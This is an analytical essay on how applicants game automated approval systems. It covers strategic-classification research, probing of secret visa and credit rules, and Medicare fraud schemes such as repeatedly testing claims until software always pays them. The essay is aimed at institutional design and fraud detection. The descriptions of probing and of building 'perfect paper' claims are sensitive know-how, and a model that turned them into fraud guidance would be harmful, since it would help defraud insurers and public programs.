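In a single application, an applicant does better by faking whenever passing that way costs less than passing through honest improvement. Two papers from 2026 examine whether repeated decisions can change this. In Huang, Alkarmi and Liu's *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, a person moves through a series of levels with rising standards and rewards. At each level, the classifier promotes her, sends her down a level, or abstains and leaves her where she is. A unit of honest improvement costs *c*⁺, and a unit of faking costs a smaller amount, *c*⁻. She has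 to fake afresh each period, but she keeps a fraction *γ* of any real skill for the next one. She values a reward in the next period at a fraction *β* of the same reward now.

An hour of study today therefore saves some study tomorrow, which lowers the effective cost of honest improvement to (1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺. If this is still more than *c*⁻, no set of thresholds can make her improve honestly. With *β* and *γ* both at 0.8, honest improvement is possible only if faking costs at least 36 percent as much as honest effort.

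Even when this test is passed, the thresholds must also suit the person. If they are too high, she fakes or gives up. If they are too low, she may fake her way up and then rely on the advantages of the higher level to improve, as when a student with good marks gets more of the teacher's attention. Huang and colleagues call these advantages the leg-up effect, and they can also help honest people. Any series of levels can sustain only limited skill without the effect, but with it a suitable series can bring people to any chosen level through honest effort alone, provided that the rewards are large enough and faking costs enough. When *β* and *γ* are 0.8, their sufficient condition requires faking to cost at least about 48 percent as much as honest improvement.

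The designer also has to know how much skill people retain and how patient they are. In simulations with starting scores taken from US credit data, Huang and colleagues found a six-level design that produced no faking. When the designer overestimated by 10 percent how much skill people retain, everyone ended up faking and the designer lost 82 percent of the design's value. When the designer overestimated people's patience by 10 percent, the loss was 33 percent. Underestimating either did little harm, so a cautious designer would assume that people are forgetful and impatient.

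The companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), compares people who never fake with people who never improve. Both types look only one step ahead. If each standard is only slightly higher than the last, the people who never fake can do better in the long run because their skills build up. This result can fail if faking is much cheaper than improvement or the rewards are very large. In the main simulation, faking cost 0.75 per unit and improvement 0.80, so faking saved only about 6 percent. Forging a document instead of earning it usually saves much more.

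Neither paper's model includes a human reviewer. The models fit a lender that raises a customer's credit limit in stages better than they fit most approve-only systems. For example, a visitor may apply for a visa only once, and someone who falsely claims that her phone was stolen cannot make the claim true through effort.

### When manipulation costs some people more

Manipulation is easier for applicants who can pay an adviser or who know someone who has been through the process. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) modeled a single rule applied to two groups, one of which could manipulate more easily. They found that the institution's best rule wrongly accepts some members of this advantaged group and wrongly rejects some members of the disadvantaged group.

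The scoring example shows why. Suppose software makes final refusals, and a point costs 0.05 to fake in the advantaged group and 0.10 in the disadvantaged group. Advantaged people can then fake up to 20 points and disadvantaged people up to 10. The correct line for everyone is a true score of 70, so the right threshold would be 90 for the advantaged group and 80 for the disadvantaged group. If the institution compromises on 85, it accepts advantaged people with true scores above 65 and rejects disadvantaged people with true scores up to 75.

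Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group helped only the institution and left both groups worse off. In the example, a subsidy that equalized the costs would let the institution raise its threshold to 90. People in both groups with a true score of 85, who previously didn't need to fake their scores, would now have to add five points. Milli and colleagues likewise found that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups and that the gap widens as the institution guards more strictly against manipulation.

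An approve-only pathway reduces this unfairness if the queue is short. With a threshold of 85 and no loss from waiting, eligible people in both groups would fake fewer than two points, and nearly everyone below the threshold would see the same reviewers. If waiting carries a loss of 0.5, advantaged people can skip the queue with a true score of about 73, while disadvantaged people need about 79. Eligible people who can neither wait nor fake fare worst. An office that wants to treat the two groups equally may therefore achieve more by hiring reviewers than by adjusting its software.

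### Whether people behave this way

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that the vast majority of this research assumes people choose the best possible response to the rule, and that most of it assumes everyone is able and willing to manipulate. Podimata adds that people seldom know the whole rule, which many institutions keep secret, and that even people who know it exactly may respond badly.

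In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours among parts of a college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. A chart showed exactly how much weight an AI system gave to each part. Each extra hour spent on the same part brought a smaller gain.

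| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

When the parts had unequal weights, people typically spent too little time on the most important one. With four parts, they gave it about four hours too few, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important part, where any time was wasted. This is only indirect evidence about fraud, because the task was hypothetical and involved honest preparation. The participants also had one attempt and no help. Someone who can try repeatedly, or who pays an adviser with hundreds of earlier clients, would probably come much closer to the best response.

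People's mistakes do not always help the institution. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that the institution can lose when qualified people misjudge the rule and fall short while unqualified people overshoot and get in. Falling short matters less on an approve-only pathway, because a qualified person who does so still has a good chance with a reviewer.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give too much weight to small chances. Someone who dreads wasting money on a failed attempt may not manipulate even when the model predicts she will. An institution that raised its threshold to stop her then refuses qualified people without preventing any manipulation, which Lv and colleagues call over-defense. Under-defense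 is the opposite error, in which people manipulate more than the institution expected and pass a threshold meant to stop them. Lv and colleagues derived both errors mathematically from assumed biases, so their results don't show how common either error is in practice.

On an approve-only pathway, setting the threshold too high does less harm than setting it too low. Suppose that nobody in the scoring example manipulates. If an office refused everyone below the threshold, a threshold of 90 would shut out two-thirds of eligible people. An approve-only office with a threshold of 88 would send 60 percent of eligible people to a reviewer and end up refusing fewer than 5 percent of all eligible people. If its threshold is too low, however, ineligible people get approvals that no reviewer sees. An office that does not know how applicants will respond should therefore start with a high threshold,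 as long as it has enough reviewers to keep the wait short.

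## How applicants learn what the system approves

Few applicants know exactly what an office's software accepts, although an office that sets a high threshold is preparing for applicants who do. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) keeps the rules of its tools internal, partly to prevent fraud, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Applicants can still learn about a secret rule from their own results and other people's, from advisers they pay, or from a leak.

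### Sources of knowledge

The speed of an approval shows applicants whether it was automated. When Lemonade pays a claim in two seconds, the customer can be sure that nobody read it, whereas somebody probably read a claim that took three days. A customer who remembers what she wrote in an instantly paid claim has an example of what the software accepts. Speed reveals less about a Canadian visitor visa, because an officer still checks admissibility after the model approves eligibility. Visa applicants have little other evidence. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part.

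Probing means submitting applications to find out what the system approves. People can also learn this unintentionally, for example by filing two honest claims and noticing that the insurer paid only the smaller one immediately. Software with fixed if-then rules, like IRCC's, treats identical files identically, so a single result reveals more about what will be approved than a human reviewer's decision does, since another reviewer might have decided differently.

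Applicants learn faster when they pool their results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German data donation platform that collected samples from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit-scoring algorithm of the company SCHUFA. A paid adviser who submits hundreds of applications builds up a similar collection privately, but its usefulness depends on which files the adviser sees. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another Canadian immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that among thousands of cases she had seen officers' notes mention risk indicators only a handful of times. She was describing refusals, which reveal little about what the software approves. A consultant who files the original applications also sees the quick approvals.

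A rule is more likely to leak when more people know it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of the visitor visa system, cites IRCC's published impact assessment, which states that officers will not know the rules behind automated approvals. That should limit leaks, although some officers help to write and review the rules. Applicants can also learn a little from official documents. A published peer review identifies the visitor visa model as a decision tree, which sorts files through a series of simple tests, but the impact assessment does not disclose which tests it uses. Rejection notices, including those that insurers send to fraudsters, can help too.

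### The dispute over airline screening

In the 2000s, researchers disagreed about how much probing could help terrorists get past airport security in the United States. A computer system rated each passenger as low or high risk, and staff searched the high-risk passengers more thoroughly. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued in 2002 that random checks can protect flights better than profiling, because passengers can see how the system has treated them.

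Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that a trial run can also bring bad news. Their example has a lone attacker who knows the following odds:

- The system has a 60 percent chance of rating him high risk.
- The basic search has a 20 percent chance of stopping him, and the thorough search an 85 percent chance.
- Staff select nobody at random for the thorough search.

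He will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25 percent.

Without a trial run, the applicant's chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41 percent, so he goes ahead. With a trial run, he has a 60 percent chance of learning that the system rates him high risk. He then gives up, because an attack would have only a 15 percent chance of success. If he instead learns that he is rated low risk, he attacks with an 80 percent chance of success. His overall chance is now 0.4 × 0.80, or 32 percent. The trial run makes a successful attack less likely because he gives up when rated high risk, even though the attack might have worked.

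The example also assumes that his rating stays the same between the trial and the attack. It leaves out random selection, so he cannot attribute a thorough search to chance. Martonosi and Barnett note that similar examples can include random selection or several attackers. They also doubt the pessimists' assumption that the system would rate members of a terrorist group independently, since intelligence services may know of links between them.

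The result depends heavily on the attacker's minimum acceptable chance of success, here 25 percent. An attacker willing to accept 10 percent would go ahead whatever he learned, so a trial run would make no difference. One who insisted on 50 percent would not attack without a trial run, but with one he would have a 32 percent chance of attacking successfully. Martonosi and Barnett later treat every minimum between 25 and 75 percent as equally likely. In this example, that assumption gives an average chance of success of about 13 percent without a trial run and 32 percent with one. Probing can backfire on an attacker, but if the paper's guess about attackers is right, it would usually help.

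### Why a referral discourages less

The reply is even weaker for approve-only systems. An attacker gives up after a bad trial run because the next attempt would probably end in his arrest or death, but a referral only sends an applicant to a reviewer, who may well approve her. IRCC states that officers approve most of the visitor record applications that its tool does not approve. (A visitor record lets someone already in Canada stay longer.) Most of the people they approve are presumably eligible, but an ineligible applicant also has some chance of approval and may lose only the time spent waiting.

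Someone who tests an insurer with a small false claim gets money as well as information if the insurer approves it, whereas an attacker who tests airport screening by taking an uneventful flight gains only information.

She may also be able to try again. Suppose that software approves an ineligible person's application 40 percent of the time and that reviewers approve 10 percent of the rest. Her chance of approval is 46 percent. If a refusal had no consequences and each attempt were independent, her chance would rise to 71 percent with two attempts and 84 percent with three. Real attempts are rarely independent, because an office can look up earlier applications. One Reddit user quoted by Das and colleagues worried that another refusal of her parents' visas would hurt their future chances. A referral alone does not put a refusal on record.

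In some offices, a referral may be worse for the applicant than this. Ziaie Moayyed argues that when software flags a visa file as high risk, officers become more likely to search for reasons to refuse it. If so, referrals would discourage some ineligible people, but only by treating eligible ones unfairly.

Another of Martonosi and Barnett's results applies better to approve-only automation. In a second example, with half of attackers rated high risk, making every search five percentage points more effective stops as many attacks as identifying attackers about 17 points more often. Everyone goes through the basic search, including people the system has misjudged. Likewise, an applicant who has learned to avoid referral faces only the checks on the automated route, so improving those checks will stop more people than improving the reviewers will.

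### What visa applicants tell each other

Das and colleagues examined how people discuss Canadian immigration on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five immigration communities, the oldest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, three of which were specifically about visitor visas. The researchers read and coded the posts in those three topics by hand, roughly 160 posts or about 5 percent of the total. They compared the discussions with IRCC's impact assessment and the peer review of its model.

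Applicants tried to work out hidden standards from other people's results. One wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, though the friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover. "Is this not enough?" the applicant asked. Others wanted to know how large a bank balance to show, whether a US visa would speed things up, and whether a family should apply together. People advised them, for example, to prove they owned property, include a letter from an employer granting leave, and give no sign of wanting to immigrate later.

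Most of this advice helps honest people prove what is true. Hiding a plan to immigrate is different, because the applicant still has the plan but the officer does not see it. Das and colleagues warn that guessing at hidden criteria may encourage misrepresentation, which would make officers check more and later applicants wait longer. They did not measure whether this had happened.

The researchers also did not test whether the applicants' theories were accurate. They note that such "folk theories" are not necessarily correct. A theory's popularity is weak evidence for it, since many people can repeat advice that began with a single refusal. The sample leaves out deleted posts, and the researchers do not treat it as representative of applicants.

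The discussions also focus on refusals, but anyone who wants to exploit the automated route would need to study approvals. IRCC's model cannot refuse a visa, so an officer made every refusal that applicants analyzed. Some of what they inferred may apply to the model too, because such models learn partly from officers' past decisions. But the posts contain little about quick approvals, and applicants rarely mentioned the algorithm. The study is good evidence that applicants pool their results, but it doesn't show that they have learned what the software approves.

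### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (2016) gives the usual argument for secrecy, that publishing an algorithm can "open the door to gaming", so even an honest designer has a strong reason to keep it secret. Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from results, but they accepted that some classifiers may work well only in secret.

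Ghalme and colleagues studied an institution that raises its threshold to allow for well-informed applicants but then hides the rule. Each applicant has to estimate the rule from a limited number of other people's results. The "price of opacity" is the institution's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is published.

A small misunderstanding about the threshold can shut out many eligible people, because people who fake their data add only as much as they think they need. In the earlier scoring example, anyone with a true score of 70 or more is eligible, and software that refuses applicants needs a threshold of 90 to keep out everyone else. If the office publishes that threshold, all eligible people can reach it. But if they believe it is 88, those with true scores below 88 fake their way to 88, and those between 88 and 90 do nothing. The software then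 refuses both groups, which together make up two-thirds of eligible people.

The damage is much smaller on an approve-only pathway. If the threshold is 88 and waiting does applicants no harm, most eligible people below it would go to a reviewer even if they knew the rule. The table assumes, as before, that reviewers wrongly refuse 8 percent of eligible people and that eligible people's scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100.

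| What applicants believe | Eligible people refused if the software can refuse | Eligible people refused if the software refers |
|---|---|---|
| The true threshold | 0% | 4.4% |
| Two points too low | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| Two points too high | 6.7% | 4.8% |

Secrecy also reduces wrongful approvals when ineligible people misjudge the rule, at least until they learn from the mistake. Suppose the approve-only office uses a threshold of 80, and ineligible people with true scores above 62 will fake their way to it if they know it. If they think the threshold is 78, they all fall short and go to a reviewer. If they think it is 82, those with true scores between 62 and 64 decide that faking is not worth it.

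Ghalme and colleagues proved that hiding a rule changes results only for applicants who would have passed if it were published. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on how many of these applicants are qualified. Secrecy is certain to reduce accuracy if the share of applicants it affects is more than twice the error rate of the published rule. For example, if a published rule gets 3 percent of decisions wrong, hiding it must reduce accuracy if that changes the results of more than 6 percent of applicants.

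They also ran simulations using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform. When applicants had seen only a few examples, secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about four points higher. The model generated the applicants' responses, and correctness was judged by Prosper's own risk scores rather than by whether borrowers repaid, so the figures are weak evidence of what a real lender would lose.

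Because Prosper's data also included a social network, Ghalme and colleagues could simulate people learning from their friends and friends of friends. In the simulation, one woman would have been approved on her true data, but nearly everyone she knew had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her data and was refused. Secrecy generally did more harm to qualified people with few connections. Das and colleagues expect a similar inequality among visa applicants, because people with unusual cases find less useful advice online.

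### Telling applicants part of the rule

An institution can also reveal partial information about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies applicants who share a belief about which rules are likely. The institution may rule out some of these rules, but not the one it uses. For decisions based on a single score, the paper proves that revealing nothing never leads to more wrongful approvals than publishing the rule, and that publishing it minimizes wrongful refusals. The proof assumes that the threshold is at least as high as the true standard and that the effort or expense of faking rises in proportion to the points added.

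Leaving applicants unsure of the rule can sometimes prevent wrongful approvals without adding any wrongful refusals. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people with at least 1.9 are qualified. Approval is worth 1, and each point costs 1 to fake. The best threshold to publish is 2, but everyone above 1 can reach it, so 45 percent of all applicants are wrongly approved. The institution could instead keep the threshold at 2 while applicants think there is a 90 percent chance that it is 1.8 and a 10 percent chance that it is 2. Unqualified people who fake would then stop at 1.8, because going further costs more than the extra 10 percent chance is worth. Qualified people need to add at most 0.1 to reach 2, which the extra chance justifies, so the institution approves all of them and no one else.

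This works only while applicants mostly believe in a false threshold, and that belief is unlikely to last once those who stopped at 1.8 compare their results. Cohen and colleagues also give an example in which publishing the threshold is best, because it is already too high for any unqualified person to reach and secrecy would give the office no protection.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the institution announce several possible rules and privately choose one. For example, a firm could say its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so candidates have to prepare for both. In a simulation with artificial data, accuracy rose from 88.4 percent with a single published rule to 99.2 percent with three possible rules. In other tests, accuracy was usually highest with a moderate amount of uncertainty. As the number of possible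 rules grew, the burden on qualified people of making sure they passed fell at first, then rose moderately.

Hiding only the threshold was much less effective. If applicants know how the software weighs each piece of information, a secret threshold has the same effect as making manipulation somewhat harder. An office would gain more by hiding the weights. But Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people act only if they can satisfy every possible rule. An applicant who risks nothing worse than a referral has little reason to be that careful, so uncertainty would probably deter fewer people on an approve-only pathway.

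### When the rule keeps changing

Secrecy causes a different problem when an institution keeps revising its rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modeled applicants who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one that replaced it, the institution's worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − *γ*), which is ten when *γ* is 0.9. Even after the institution finds the right rule, it keeps making mistakes until applicants stop following the old ones.

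Mistakes can also multiply because the institution no longer sees some applicants' true data. In the standard model, people who know they cannot pass a published rule leave their data alone, so the institution sees the truth about everyone it refuses. When the rule is secret, some of these people change their data in the hope of satisfying an outdated rule. If ten kinds of applicant can all submit the same data, the worst-case number of mistakes may again be about ten times higher.

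These limits are for the worst possible sequence of applicants and are not forecasts. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that the institution learns the right answer after every decision. An approve-only office does not get that answer after most approvals, which makes its task harder. The peer reviewers of Canada's visitor visa model endorsed retraining it every three months, so advice from last year's applicants may describe a rule that has changed. Honest applicants who follow old advice can still persuade an officer, but the office will find it harder to learn from their files.

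IRCC's secrecy about its software is therefore easier to defend than secrecy about a system that refuses people. Secrecy probably prevents some wrongful approvals, and an eligible person who misjudges the rule still gets a human decision, though she has to wait for it. Secrecy will become less effective as applicants collect more results, so the department should choose thresholds that would still work if the rule became public. It could then keep the rule secret and select some applications for review at random as extra precautions.

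This defense does not extend to the standards officers apply. Cassandra Fultz, who also represents visa applicants, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals that say only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay", without discussing the evidence. An eligible applicant the software has not approved needs to know what will satisfy the officer, and most of the Reddit discussions were about this. Clearer standards would reveal a little about a model trained on officers' decisions, but IRCC could explain how much money a traveler needs for a four-hour layover without revealing which files its software approves.

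## Health insurance claims paid by computer

A company that bills American health insurers can send in thousands of claims and see which ones the computer pays, whereas Canadian visa applicants have mostly refusals to learn from. Malcolm Sparrow, a former British detective who teaches at Harvard, has studied this problem since the 1990s, mainly in Medicaid and in Medicare, the federal insurance program for elderly and disabled people. In *Automation Fosters Health Care Fraud*, Sparrow (1996) put the two programs' payments at about $1 billion every working day and expected computers to handle virtually all Medicare claims by 2000, most of them without human involvement.

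The computer systems that pay health insurance claims are not approve-only, because they also reject claims and send out the reason. Their history shows how people exploit fast, predictable payment, but it cannot isolate the effect of a rule that stops software from refusing. Approval works much as it does in an approve-only system, because if a claim passes the automated checks, the insurer pays it without anyone reading it. Doctors, clinics and equipment suppliers submit these claims after the supposed treatment, whereas the state laws on AI denials mostly concern prior authorization requests.

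### Consistent claims and true claims

Suppose a clinic bills for a wrist X-ray. The software checks that the procedure fits the diagnosis, that the price is within limits, and that the policy covers this patient, procedure and provider. It stops the claim if the listed diagnosis is an ear infection. A claim that lists a broken wrist and a normal price passes, even if the patient has never hurt her wrist or heard of the clinic.

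These are consistency checks, which compare the parts of a claim with one another and with the insurer's rules. Checking whether a claim is true requires information from outside it, such as a call to ask the patient whether she had an X-ray. Sparrow (2009), in *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the industry had almost no routine procedures for checking this. He said it was good at payment accuracy (processing claims correctly as presented) but terrible at crime control, so the rule for thieves was to "bill your lies correctly." Consistency checks work best against honest providers, who make coding mistakes and test the limits of what a policy covers, because someone who invents a treatment can also invent a diagnosis to match.

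In what investigators call "perfect paper schemes", thieves test the system until they find a combination of diagnosis, procedure and price that it always pays. They then spread their false bills thinly over many patients and providers, according to the publisher's description of *License to Steal* (Sparrow, 2000). Automation makes such a combination more valuable because a computer that pays a claim today will pay 10,000 similar claims next week, and quality controls make this more certain by removing variation. A clerk might have noticed that a stack of claims looked oddly alike, but software flags only the oddities that someone predicted. In 1988 a New York court convicted the director of a medical center that had billed Medicaid for nearly 400,000 imaginary visits over seven years. The center's computers produced about 12,000 visits a month, with medical charts to support them.

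Sparrow doubted that more checks of the same kind would help. He wrote that thieves usually learn to get around a fixed set of controls in less than a week, though he gave no data for this. His stronger reason was that a false claim often contains nothing that distinguishes it from a true one, so the insurer has to look for patterns across many claims or ask the patient.

### How rejections help a thief

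Sparrow's best-known example is an imaginary crook called Billy, who registers as a Medicare provider and bills for patients he never sees, using stolen lists of patients' and doctors' identification numbers. His one weakness is that perhaps one in a hundred people on his lists is dead, deported or in prison, and he doesn't know which.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose Billy submits 10,000 claims for $200 each, and 100 of them name dead patients:

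1. The software rejects those 100 claims and tells Billy that each patient died before the date of service.
2. It pays the other 9,900 claims, worth $1.98 million.
3. Billy deletes the 100 names. His next batch contains nothing that this check can find.

The rejections cost Billy 1 percent of his income and give him information he would have paid for. Government inspectors nevertheless kept recommending better death records so that Medicare could automatically reject more claims for dead patients. Sparrow wanted Medicare to hold all of the biller's other claims and investigate, because a business that bills for treating dead patients is very likely to be submitting false claims for living ones too.

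On an approve-only pathway, the software would have to refer Billy's 100 impossible claims to reviewers, which could be an advantage. If each referral had an independent 2 percent chance of leading the reviewer to look into the company behind it, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one reviewer did. But if reviewers only refused each claim and gave the reason, Billy would still learn which claims to remove from his list, just more slowly than he did from the software. Reviewers would also need the power to stop payment on the 9,900 claims the software had already approved.

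### Claims for the dead

Most of the evidence in Sparrow's testimony came from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), which found that Medicare had paid $20.6 million in 1997 for services that began after the patient's death. A 2006 report found another $27.3 million in Medicaid payments across ten states. Senate investigators reported in 2008 that Medicare had paid between $60 million and $92 million from 2000 to 2007 for services and equipment ordered in the names of dead doctors, many of whom had died more than ten years earlier. Medical Device Daily reported that the investigators had counted more than 478,000 claims, totaling about $76 million, that used the numbers of about 17,000 doctors.

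Sparrow argued that the schemes behind such claims were probably at least 100 times as large as the claims themselves. If no more than 1 percent of the identities on a stolen list are impossible, and the thief uses the whole list evenly, then each impossible claim implies at least 99 others that look normal. By this reasoning, the 1997 payments imply about $2 billion of fraud, and the claims involving dead doctors imply $6 billion to $9 billion over eight years. Sparrow acknowledged that there was "no empirical evidence" for the size of the schemes.

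The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the impossible claims having come from stolen lists, and many may not have. HHS OIG's *Medicare Payments for Services After Date of Death* estimated the $20.6 million from a 1 percent sample of claims. For $12.6 million of it, Medicare had not yet received the date of death when it processed the claim, and it processed three-quarters of those claims within 45 days of the death. The missing dates explain only why Medicare paid. Some of the billers may have been honest suppliers who had not yet heard that a customer had died, in which case their claims were not part of a hidden scheme. Sparrow anticipated this objection, pointing out that a significant share of the claims showed new treatment starting more than a month after death, which is harder to explain innocently. If only a quarter of the money went to people with stolen lists, the estimate for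 1997 falls from $2 billion to about $500 million.

The 1 percent figure is also a guess, and it may be too high. HHS OIG later described an equipment supplier whom prosecutors charged in 2008 over $2.1 million of claims for services he never provided. Ten of the claims named dead patients. If his claims averaged $160, about the same as the payments on dead doctors' orders, he filed about 13,000, and fewer than one in a thousand named a dead patient. The right multiplier would then be over 1,000. If his claims averaged $2,100, he filed 1,000, and the right multiplier would be 100.

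Sparrow's multiple is therefore a good reason to investigate but a poor estimate of losses. Even $2 billion would be less than 1 percent of the $249 billion that Medicare and Medicaid paid out in 1995, so it could not support the loss rates of 10 percent or more that he considered possible. However, counting dead patients misses thieves whose lists include only living patients, and real clinics that bill for treatment their patients don't need.

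Medicare improved its automatic checks. In 2008 it began comparing doctors' names with federal death records, as KFF Health News' *CMS Official Kuhn Tells Panel New System Will Prevent Fraudulent Medicare Claims* describes. By 2016, an HHS OIG audit found that Medicare generally did not pay when its records showed that the patient had died, and that it had failed to find and recover only $426,000. Sparrow expected these improvements to help Billy.

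HHS OIG also came closer to following his advice by studying claims that Medicare had rejected. Its *Medicare Payments Made on Behalf of Deceased Beneficiaries in 2011* identified about 250 providers and suppliers with many claims for dead patients, including one with more than 2,000 unpaid claims in one year, and called this a possible sign of fraud. HealthLeaders reported that Medicare said it was considering a model to flag such billers.

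### Audits that trusted the records

Nobody knew the total loss in 2009, because the main audits were not designed to find fraud. From 1996 to 2002, HHS OIG took a random sample of paid Medicare claims each year and asked the providers to mail in their medical records. The auditors assumed the records were true, did not meet the providers, and contacted few of the patients. Estimated overpayments fell from 14 percent, or $23 billion a year, in the first study to 6 to 7 percent in later ones. The Clinton administration treated the drop as evidence that it had cut fraud in half. But Congress's auditors pointed out in 2000 that OIG had assumed every record represented "actual services provided," so the true figure was higher by an unknown amount. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, took over the studies in 2003 and used a method that Sparrow considered equally weak.

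A sample of this kind repeats the consistency check on more documents. It will catch a clinic that lost its notes but not one that made them up, so the New York medical center with the computer-generated charts would probably have passed.

Sparrow took his benchmark from credit card companies, which regarded fraud losses of 0.1 percent of transaction volume as an acceptable business risk. Estimates for health care ranged from 3 to 14 percent, and a rate of 10 percent would be 100 times the card benchmark. But this compares a target with guesses, and Sparrow himself had written in 1996 that a government estimate of 10 percent had "no basis in fact."

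There is still good reason to expect higher losses in health care. A cardholder has to pay for an unfamiliar purchase on her bill unless she complains, whereas a patient may owe little or nothing for an unfamiliar treatment on her insurance statement. Health insurers also spent only about 0.1 percent of their payouts on controls. HHS OIG reported returns of about $17 for each dollar spent, and Sparrow concluded that budgets should grow by a factor of 10 or 20. But the $17 is an average, and investigators presumably take the easiest cases first. A budget 20 times as large would therefore return much less per dollar, though it could still be worthwhile.

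### The catheter scheme

In June 2025 the US government announced charges against 324 people over $14.6 billion in allegedly false health claims. CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025) attributes $10.6 billion of this to one group, which billed Medicare for urinary catheters and other equipment. According to the IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025), the group operated from Russia and elsewhere. It bought dozens of American supply companies that could already bill Medicare, put them in the names of stand-in owners, and used the stolen identities of more than a million people. When the authorities shut down a company, the group bought another.

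Each claim was plausible on its own, but the total was implausibly large. Diamond and Weber report in *Inside Operation Gold Rush, largest health care fraud bust in U.S. history* that the companies used the names of over 7,000 doctors to bill for more than 1 billion catheters. Fraud experts told Diamond and Weber that cheap products attract less scrutiny than surgery or expensive equipment. One company in Kentucky billed about $667 million from a small office where investigators found empty shelves.

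Of the $10.6 billion billed, Medicare was due to pay $4.45 billion. The difference presumably reflects rejected claims and Medicare's lower prices. As Sparrow would have predicted, the checks on individual claims let the $4.45 billion through. Government analysts looking at whole companies then spotted the abnormal billing, and CMS suspended payments to those companies. Medicare paid about $41 million, less than 1 percent of the amount due. Medicare and its contractors also received more than 400,000 complaints about the scheme.

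Private insurers did much worse. Many Medicare patients have supplemental insurance, which covers roughly the 20 percent of equipment costs that Medicare leaves unpaid. These insurers paid the group about $900 million. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Ibrahim Khaldoon Hilmi* (2026), an indictment over a continuation of the scheme, explains that their contracts obliged them to pay their share of any claim that Medicare had processed, even if Medicare then suspended its own payment. Medicare's software was in effect approving claims for these insurers too.

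The indictment also shows why the group kept going. A Florida company billed insurers at least $3.34 billion between November 2024 and September 2025. The insurers processed $1.78 billion of this as paid, but Medicare held nearly all of it, and about $3.5 million, or 0.2 percent of the approved amount, reached the company's bank accounts. The group had bought the Kentucky company for $200,000, so if the Florida one cost about the same, $3.5 million was still an excellent return. The organizers abroad also faced less risk of prison than the stand-in owners. Because false claims cost almost nothing to send, blocking 99.8 percent of the money may not deter anyone.

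### Schemes that look more like medicine

The share of the money that insurers paid varied greatly. The table draws on the sources above and on the Justice Department's *2025 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2025), a set of case summaries. All the figures are allegations.

| Alleged scheme | Billed | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheters and other equipment | $10.6 billion | $941 million | 9% |
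| Florida equipment company | $3.34 billion | $3.5 million | 0.1% |
| Skin grafts for wounds, Arizona | Over $1 billion | Over $600 million | About 60% |
| Equipment and tests, with fake consent recordings made with AI | $703 million | $418 million | 59% |
| Addiction treatment, Arizona | $650 million | $564 million | 87% |
| Prescription drugs, California | $269 million | $179 million | 66% |

Medicare's analytics were most effective against companies that billed enormous sums for equipment nobody received. The graft and addiction cases involved real patients, and nurses did apply the grafts, often to wounds that didn't need them. Such billing is harder to tell from ordinary medicine. Some of the difference may also come from the payers, since state Medicaid programs, rather than Medicare, paid for the Arizona addiction treatment and the California drugs. When Arizona's program audited the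 addiction clinics, the clinics sent in therapy notes for sessions that had never taken place.

The 2026 operation led to charges against 455 people over more than $6.5 billion in claims. CMS had also suspended more than $10 billion before payment, and HHS OIG was seeking its return to Medicare's trust fund, according to Department of Labor OIG's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026), a copy of the Justice Department's announcement. The suspended money may include some from the catheter scheme. The total does not indicate how much the analysts missed. In October 2026, federal prosecutors in California charged 15 people over an alleged $2 billion, and the state charged 103 Medicaid providers, according to Deese (2026), in *More than 100 arrested in $2B California healthcare fraud crackdowns*.

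Several of the 2026 cases show that adding up claims can expose suspicious billing even when each claim looks fine. An Illinois provider allegedly billed Medicaid for at least 500 hours of counseling a day, more than its staff could have given even by working around the clock. Adult daycare centers in New York with room for 30 people allegedly billed for hundreds a day.

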